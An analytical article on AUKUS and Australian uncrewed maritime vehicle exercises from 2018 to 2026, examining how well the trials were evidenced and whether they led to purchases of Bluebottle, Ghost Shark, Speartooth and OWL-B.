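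That summer, the AUKUS countries and Japan also tested a secure link by using it to launch an uncrewed aircraft from thousands of kilometres away, which then collected targeting data. The test may have been the Maritime Big Play activity that Japan joined in August. The series returned to Portugal for REPMUS, where personnel tested different command arrangements for uncrewed vehicles.

The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that a larger exercise began on Australia's east coast in late 2025, with over 200 people and about 30 "next-generation capabilities". Operators used an OWL-B, an Australian flying weapon, to strike a target at long range, and they tried new payloads on the underwater vehicle Speartooth. Two companies brought electronic warfare equipment, including a system for electronic deception. Company engineers adapted their equipment during the exercise. This is a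 sensible way to improve a prototype, but results are harder to measure when the equipment keeps changing.

### Hawaii, Scotland and San Diego

Underwater communication remained a weak point in 2026. In July, at the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii, Australian and American acoustic equipment worked together using Rock Lobster, a relay that Australia had helped develop. Justin Dinale, who leads Australian defence research on communications for maritime robots, said the exercise had revealed ways to communicate better with partners' systems, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026).

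On 13 September, Excalibur launched an unarmed American Mk 48 torpedo off Scotland. The test was meant to prove the connection between the weapon and the vehicle, according to Rafidiarimanda (2026) in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*. Britain's own submarines use a different torpedo, so the launch was a practical test of interoperability, though more of equipment than of operators.

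Maritime Big Play Pacific followed off San Diego in October. For a week, the three countries tested crewed and uncrewed systems in anti-submarine warfare, strike, resupply under threat and seabed operations. Britain led the anti-submarine part and brought 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two practice targets, according to Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026). Before the exercise, Australia announced plans to test new payloads for its uncrewed vehicles (Defence Ministers, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*, 2026).

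Two British companies demonstrated software to address problems with underwater communication. One program uses data on local sea conditions to predict how well an acoustic link will work, so planners can choose where to put their equipment. The other lets underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves with less direction from a command centre, which should help when links fail. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), a republished British government announcement, describes both programs but gives no measured results.

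### How good the evidence is

The three governments have shown that control of uncrewed vehicles can pass between countries and across oceans. After AW24, Michael Shoebridge, a critic of Australian defence policy, complained that the government had rebranded an old exercise as an AUKUS one, and in *Defence’s recycled autonomy announcements* (2024) he called the series a "perpetual demonstration machine". His criticism is fair about much of the publicity, which had changed little since 2018, but less fair about the control trials, because the published accounts of AW18 and AW22 describe nothing like the exchange of control across the Pacific.

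The official totals are a poor guide to the size of the two exercises, because both include equipment other than vehicles. The Royal Navy called the 30 systems at AW24 "autonomous platforms", but its description of them included sonobuoys, which are sensors. The 30 or so "capabilities" of late 2025 included electronic warfare payloads.

Madeline Mortelmans, a senior US defence official, went much further in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Defense Official Statement on AUKUS Pillar 2 and Exercise Maritime Big Play* (2024), stating that the series lets the partners practise "fielding and maintaining thousands of uncrewed systems". About 30 systems took part in AW24, and keeping thousands of vehicles fuelled, repaired and connected is a very different job. Mortelmans may have meant the size of the fleets the partners were preparing for. The command's news story about the event, *'Maritime Big Play'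 in Pacific Demonstrates AUKUS Partner Compatibility* (2024), repeated the point without the word "thousands".

The governments have published no delay times for any of these control trials. Nor have they published how many handovers they attempted and how many failed. Even 20 successes in a row would leave room for a fairly high failure rate. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is given by

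(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14.

In other words, up to one handover in seven might still fail.

An enemy would probably start by jamming the control links. The American balloons were meant for places where an enemy blocks communications, and the Australians tested electronic warfare equipment in late 2025. But the governments also have not published whether anyone jammed the links during a handover, how strongly, or what the vehicles then did.

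The rules on weapon use are missing too, which matters more now that the series includes live strikes. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Launches First Pillar II Signature Project in Undersea Autonomy* reports that any weapons on the project's underwater vehicles will be under human control, consistent with international humanitarian law, but doesn't specify which country will have that control. If an Australian operator is directing a British vehicle, the two countries need to agree in advance who may order an attack, whose rules apply and whether the British can stop it. They may well have done so in private. EX2's *EX Autonomous Warrior becomes AUKUS Maritime Big Play* describes the exercises as classified, which could explain many of these gaps.

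Officials argue that the exercises are meant to do more than produce test results. One told reporters at AW24 that when a partner brings new equipment, the others can't wait weeks or months to connect it. The Australian Department of Defence likewise says the series helps the partners develop common, open standards, so they can adopt new technology faster. The argument is persuasive because a perfect score for one vehicle would reveal little about whether the next one would connect, and engineers often don't find out that two systems interpret the same message differently until they try to use them together.

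The partners could also measure this benefit by recording how many hours it takes to connect an unfamiliar vehicle and how many vehicles connect without specially written software. If the standards are working, connecting a vehicle should take less time from one exercise to the next, and more vehicles should connect without special software. The governments have published neither figure. One of the Royal Navy's aims for 2026 was a shared test environment for simulating operations, where engineers could repeat the same handover hundreds of times, with and without jamming, before trying it at sea.

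## Which vehicles were tested and which were bought

The Navy has bought two of the Australian vehicles from these exercises in quantity: the Bluebottle, a small surveillance boat, and Ghost Shark, a large underwater vehicle. The government also plans a fleet of Speartooth, another underwater vehicle. The OWL-B, a flying weapon, has hit a target in a trial, but no purchase appears in the public accounts of its trials. Defence began paying for Bluebottle and Ghost Shark before either appeared at an Autonomous Warrior exercise, so the exercises can't have started those programmes. They may still have affected what the Navy bought, how much of it and when.

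### Mine hunters at AW18

At AW18, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DST), the Navy and five companies jointly used underwater vehicles to search simulated minefields. The vehicles sent images to nearby boats, which relayed them to the operators. According to DST, this saved a lot of time because the vehicles didn't have to surface to deliver their data. One of them was the REMUS 100, a small survey vehicle. BlueZone Group's *Successful Demonstrations at Autonomous Warrior 2018* describes how the REMUS 100 worked with a larger REMUS 600, fitted with a laser scanner, to find and identify mine-like objects.

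The Navy was already due to receive two REMUS 100s in 2019, and seven Bluefin underwater vehicles for mine hunting under a separate project. The decision to buy these vehicles came before the demonstration, which could still teach sailors how to use this kind of equipment.

BlueZone also showed the Z-Boat, a small survey boat that searched shallow water for mines with sonar. The trade magazine ADBR reported that Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, brought the AQS-24B, a mine-hunting sensor that an uncrewed boat tows. The accounts of these demonstrations don't mention an Australian order for either product, though the companies may have sold some since. Governments announce contracts but rarely announce decisions not to buy, so outsiders can't work out what share of exhibitors eventually won an order.

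### Bluebottle

The Bluebottle, made by the Sydney company Ocius, runs on solar, wind and wave power and can stay at sea for months. It patrols at no more than about 6 knots, too slow to chase anything, so its job is to watch and listen, then call in a crewed ship or aircraft.

Defence put A$2.85 million into a demonstrator in September 2015, according to Ocius (2017). In August 2017, 15 months before AW18, a prototype named Bruce towed a Thales sonar array off Jervis Bay while the Chief of the Defence Force watched. The array is a long line of underwater microphones used to detect submarines. Ocius chief executive Robert Dane told Durrant of Australian Defence Magazine that the array did better than expected because the boat was so quiet.

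Bruce carried the array again at AW18. On 22 November 2018, the day before the exercise ended, *OCIUS Technology Awarded Defence Innovation Hub contract* (Chan, 2018) reported that Ocius had won A$1.7 million to study a network of such vessels. Defence had almost certainly chosen Ocius before anyone could analyse the AW18 results. Another A$5.5 million for development followed in June 2020, according to *Growing Australia's defence industry through innovation* (Defence Ministers, 2020).

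In ordinary use, five Bluebottles built under an earlier contract covered nearly 23,000 nautical miles in 15 months. In October 2022, an army surveillance unit used one for two weeks to look for foreign fishing vessels off north-western Australia. EX2 reported that this was the boat's first live operation. An Ocius employee worked in the unit's headquarters throughout.

A month later, the Navy ordered five more Bluebottles for A$4.9 million, according to Shephard's *Australian navy acquires five Bluebottle USVs*. AW22 was six months earlier, but Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's coverage emphasised how large an area the Navy has to patrol and how far the first five boats had travelled. Distance is a rather weak measure for a vessel that often has to stay in one place. The two-week patrol was probably more informative, because the army was using the boat for a real task.

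AW23 tested the Bluebottle's ability to hunt submarines. *Ocius at AW23* (Dane, 2023) describes how the visiting American ships and Bluebottles fitted with Thales sonar tracked a Saab underwater vehicle that imitates a submarine. Together with a Speartooth, they then directed Navy helicopters to it. The boats worked in three-metre swells and winds of 25 to 30 knots, with one reading of 49.5 knots.

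The weather makes this a better test than a demonstration in calm water. But Dane was selling the boat, and doesn't give detection ranges or the numbers of missed detections and false alarms. The organisers had also scheduled the scenarios well in advance, so the operators may have known when to expect a target.

In March 2026, Defence agreed to buy 40 more Bluebottles over five years. This would bring the fleet to 55, according to Defence Ministers' *Albanese Government invests $176 million in new fleet of Australian-made uncrewed vessels* (2026). Ocius (2026) reported that most of the 15 existing boats were already monitoring Australia's northern approaches. Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, said the boats spent an average of about 75 days at sea per deployment, and some stayed out for more than six months.

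In the same remarks, published in Defence Ministers' *Press Conference, Canberra* (2026), Conroy valued the contract at "$126 million". Majumdar's *Royal Australian Navy to procure Bluebottle surveillance USVs* shows that this price is in US dollars. The Australian figure is A$176 million.

This is A$4.4 million per boat, compared with A$0.98 million in 2022. The newer figure probably covers more than the boats, since Ocius described it as an investment in the Bluebottle "capability", but Defence hasn't published a breakdown. In August 2026, Ocius announced it was buying towed sonars for its Bluebottles from two suppliers. One of the sonars is the Thales type used at AW23, according to Majumdar in *Ocius to integrate ThayerMahan, Thales sonar systems onto Bluebottle USVs*.

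### Ghost Shark

Ghost Shark is an uncrewed submarine for long-range surveillance and strike. The American company Anduril develops it in Australia with DST and the Navy. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Anduril and RAN in talks for AUVs* put the 2022 development programme at about A$140 million (US$100 million) for three prototypes over three years. On 1 June 2022, days after AW22 ended, the Australian Department of Defence (2022) said it would also receive a smaller underwater vehicle so that testing could start in early 2023.

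The government has given two accounts of who paid for the development. In April 2024, Conroy said that Defence and Anduril had each put in over A$70 million. In September 2025, the government claimed to have invested about A$140 million itself. ASCA's *Ghost Shark Mission Zero* describes a further joint investment of A$20.1 million, announced in August 2024, but even if Defence had paid all of it, its share would have been only around A$90 million. The later figure may include other spending, or it may count Anduril's half as the government's.

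The first prototype arrived in April 2024, a year early and on budget, according to Conroy. That month he announced that Ghost Shark would move into production if it kept meeting its performance targets (transcript in Defence Ministers' *National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program, Ghost Shark* (2024)). The August money was to build the supply chain and a factory.

AW24 came only afterwards and was the first publicised exercise to include Ghost Shark, as Naval News noted. TWZ's *Our First Look At The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Underwater* (2024) reports that Defence's video of the event gave the public its first look at the vehicle under water. The clips are evidence that Ghost Shark can operate submerged, but not that it can find a target, stay hidden or return from a long mission.

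Defence signed the production contract in September 2025. It is worth A$1.7 billion over five years and covers delivery, maintenance and further development, according to Defence Ministers' *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025). Shephard's *Anduril Australia wins A$1.7 billion Ghost Shark XL-AUV contract* reported that the number of vehicles is secret, so nobody outside the programme can calculate the price of each one.

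Industry figures described "numerous teething problems" during development in The Nightly's *Australian navy to soon operate ‘ghost shark’ submarine drones*, and the government replied that it had dealt with the concerns from sea trials. Anduril finished the first production vehicle in January 2026, according to *New payloads take Australian navy to next milestone in uncrewed system development* (Cazalet, 2026), only slightly later than the target of late 2025.

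On 19 October 2026, the government revealed what Ghost Shark could carry. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, reported that the payloads include sea mines, a cache of supplies that the vehicle can deliver remotely, and a swarm of Altius-600s, small aircraft that can circle an area and then attack.

The Defence Ministers said the announcement built on three years of payload tests with AUKUS partners at Maritime Big Play, and that some of the payloads would be included in the San Diego exercise that month. They gave no results. The anonymous Ghost Fleet Journal (2026), in *Australia’s Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential*, makes the fair point that disclosing a payload doesn't show that it works repeatedly.

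### Speartooth, OWL-B and the budget

Speartooth, made by C2 Robotics, is smaller than Ghost Shark. It took part in AW23 and AW24, and operators tried new payloads on it in late 2025. In 2026, the government confirmed plans to fund a fleet, according to Defence Connect's *2026 National Defence Strategy*. Because the exercises came before the fleet, Speartooth's history fits the idea that trials lead to purchases better than Ghost Shark's does. But a plan is weaker than a contract, because a government can shrink or drop it, and it's unclear from the dates alone why the government chose Speartooth.

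Innovaero's OWL-B is a loitering munition, a weapon that can circle in the air until it has a target. It appeared at AW24 and carried out the long-range strike in late 2025.

The 2026 defence plan sets aside A$4.8 billion to A$5.8 billion over the decade for uncrewed undersea warfare, including the A$1.7 billion for Ghost Shark. In 2024, Conroy gave a range of A$5.2 billion to A$7.2 billion for uncrewed undersea systems. The upper limit fell by A$1.4 billion, unless the two ranges cover different things.

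### What an exercise could have changed

During AW24, DefenseScoop asked whether the participants had chosen any systems to field sooner. A senior defence official, speaking anonymously, said some Australian surface vessels were already in use, but that nobody had yet decided to acquire or speed up any system, because the exercise wasn't over (DefenseScoop). Conroy, however, had announced Ghost Shark's move into production six months earlier. The official may have meant only decisions arising from the exercise. Conroy's announcement was also conditional on the vehicle's future performance, so AW24 could in principle have stopped or delayed the purchase.

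A success there could have done much less. Suppose Defence was already 90% sure that Ghost Shark was good enough. Suppose also that a good vehicle would pass a supervised demonstration 95% of the time, and an inadequate one 60% of the time, because the demonstration is fairly easy. After a pass, the probability that the vehicle is good becomes

(0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.93.

After a failure, it becomes

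(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.53.

These numbers are invented, but whenever a buyer already trusts a product, passing an easy test should add little confidence, while failing one should make the buyer reconsider. The exercise would add much more confidence only if it were hard enough that an inadequate vehicle would usually fail.

Conroy gave other reasons for Ghost Shark's speed. In 2024 he said the project moved so fast partly because Anduril had put in its own money, which made approval easy. When he opened the factory in October 2025, he called it an example of what happens when the government gets decision-making and procurement right (Defence Ministers' *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening* (2025)). Sea trials of the prototypes must have mattered too, because production depended on performance, but the developers could run those trials without a multinational exercise.

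The case that trials speed up purchases is stronger for Bluebottle. Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, then Chief of Navy, called the 2026 order the culmination of "a significant amount of testing and trials", and Dane described ten years of work with people in the Navy. By then the Navy knew the boat well, which should have made a large order less risky.

Much of that knowledge came from patrols, though. Months at sea through cyclones are better evidence of endurance than two weeks at Jervis Bay. The exercises offered practice with American ships, Australian helicopters and a target that behaved like a submarine, which patrols rarely could. AW23 is therefore more likely to have influenced the Bluebottle's role in hunting submarines than the decision to buy 40 of them. A critic could also reasonably ask why it took ten years of trials to produce one large order.

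After buying a vehicle, the Navy can still use exercises to test new equipment on it. At AW24, defence scientists put an experimental neuromorphic sensing system on a Bluebottle, EX2 reported. Neuromorphic electronics work somewhat like nerve cells.

### From prototype to fleet

The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA) is the Australian defence body that funds turning prototypes into usable equipment. Conroy said in 2024 that it had about A$3.5 billion. He complained that Australia had long funded good ideas without giving them any path to production, and presented Ghost Shark as "mission zero" of the new approach. Ghost Shark's development began in 2022, before ASCA opened in 2023, so this slightly overstates ASCA's role. ASCA did help take the project towards production, and later worked on the payloads.

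ASCA also tries to solve a funding problem, since exhibitors at AW18 had to pay their own way. Tanya Monro, the Chief Defence Scientist, said that Defence prefers companies to invest alongside it but needs to cover the costs of small and medium-sized ones. A small company can hardly spend A$70 million, as Anduril did, even if its prototype performs well.

Some of the AUKUS money for smaller companies comes through competitions. Defence awarded A$6.2 million to three Australian-based companies under a 2025 AUKUS scheme, according to a headline on the same page as EX2's *Ocius Technology awarded $176 million contract to mass-produce Bluebottle USVs*. The scheme was probably the competition for better underwater control that the three governments opened that March. The award is worth less than 0.4% of the Ghost Shark contract.

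### Has AUKUS fielded anything?

Michael Shoebridge's complaint about a "perpetual demonstration machine" is stronger against AUKUS Pillar II than against the Australian Navy, which now has a growing fleet of uncrewed vehicles. *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project*, a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, records criticism that Pillar II has moved more slowly than the submarine programme. DTR's *AUKUS Pillar II tees off on USVs* (2026) reports that companies had trouble even working out where Pillar II might offer them business.

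The purchases of Bluebottle and Ghost Shark are weak evidence against this criticism, because both would probably have gone ahead without Pillar II. Defence first funded Bluebottle six years before AUKUS existed, and Ghost Shark came from an agreement between Australia and Anduril.

On 30 May 2026, the AUKUS governments announced a payload project, the first "signature project" of Pillar II. The three countries will develop payloads and supporting systems for their uncrewed underwater vehicles, with delivery starting in 2027. The intended uses include protecting seabed infrastructure, surveillance, strike, moving supplies, and hunting submarines and mines, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, said the countries were putting "real money" into the project (Defence Ministers, 2026).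 The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities* presents it as proof that AUKUS can deliver quickly.

That is premature, given that the announcement came more than four and a half years after the partnership began and before any deliveries. A better defence of Pillar II is that it doesn't need to buy its own vehicles because each country is already buying them, and a payload that fits them all could spare the partners from developing the same thing three times. The British Excalibur's launch of an American torpedo in September 2026 was a practical example, but it was also another test, and critics say AUKUS has already run plenty of tests.
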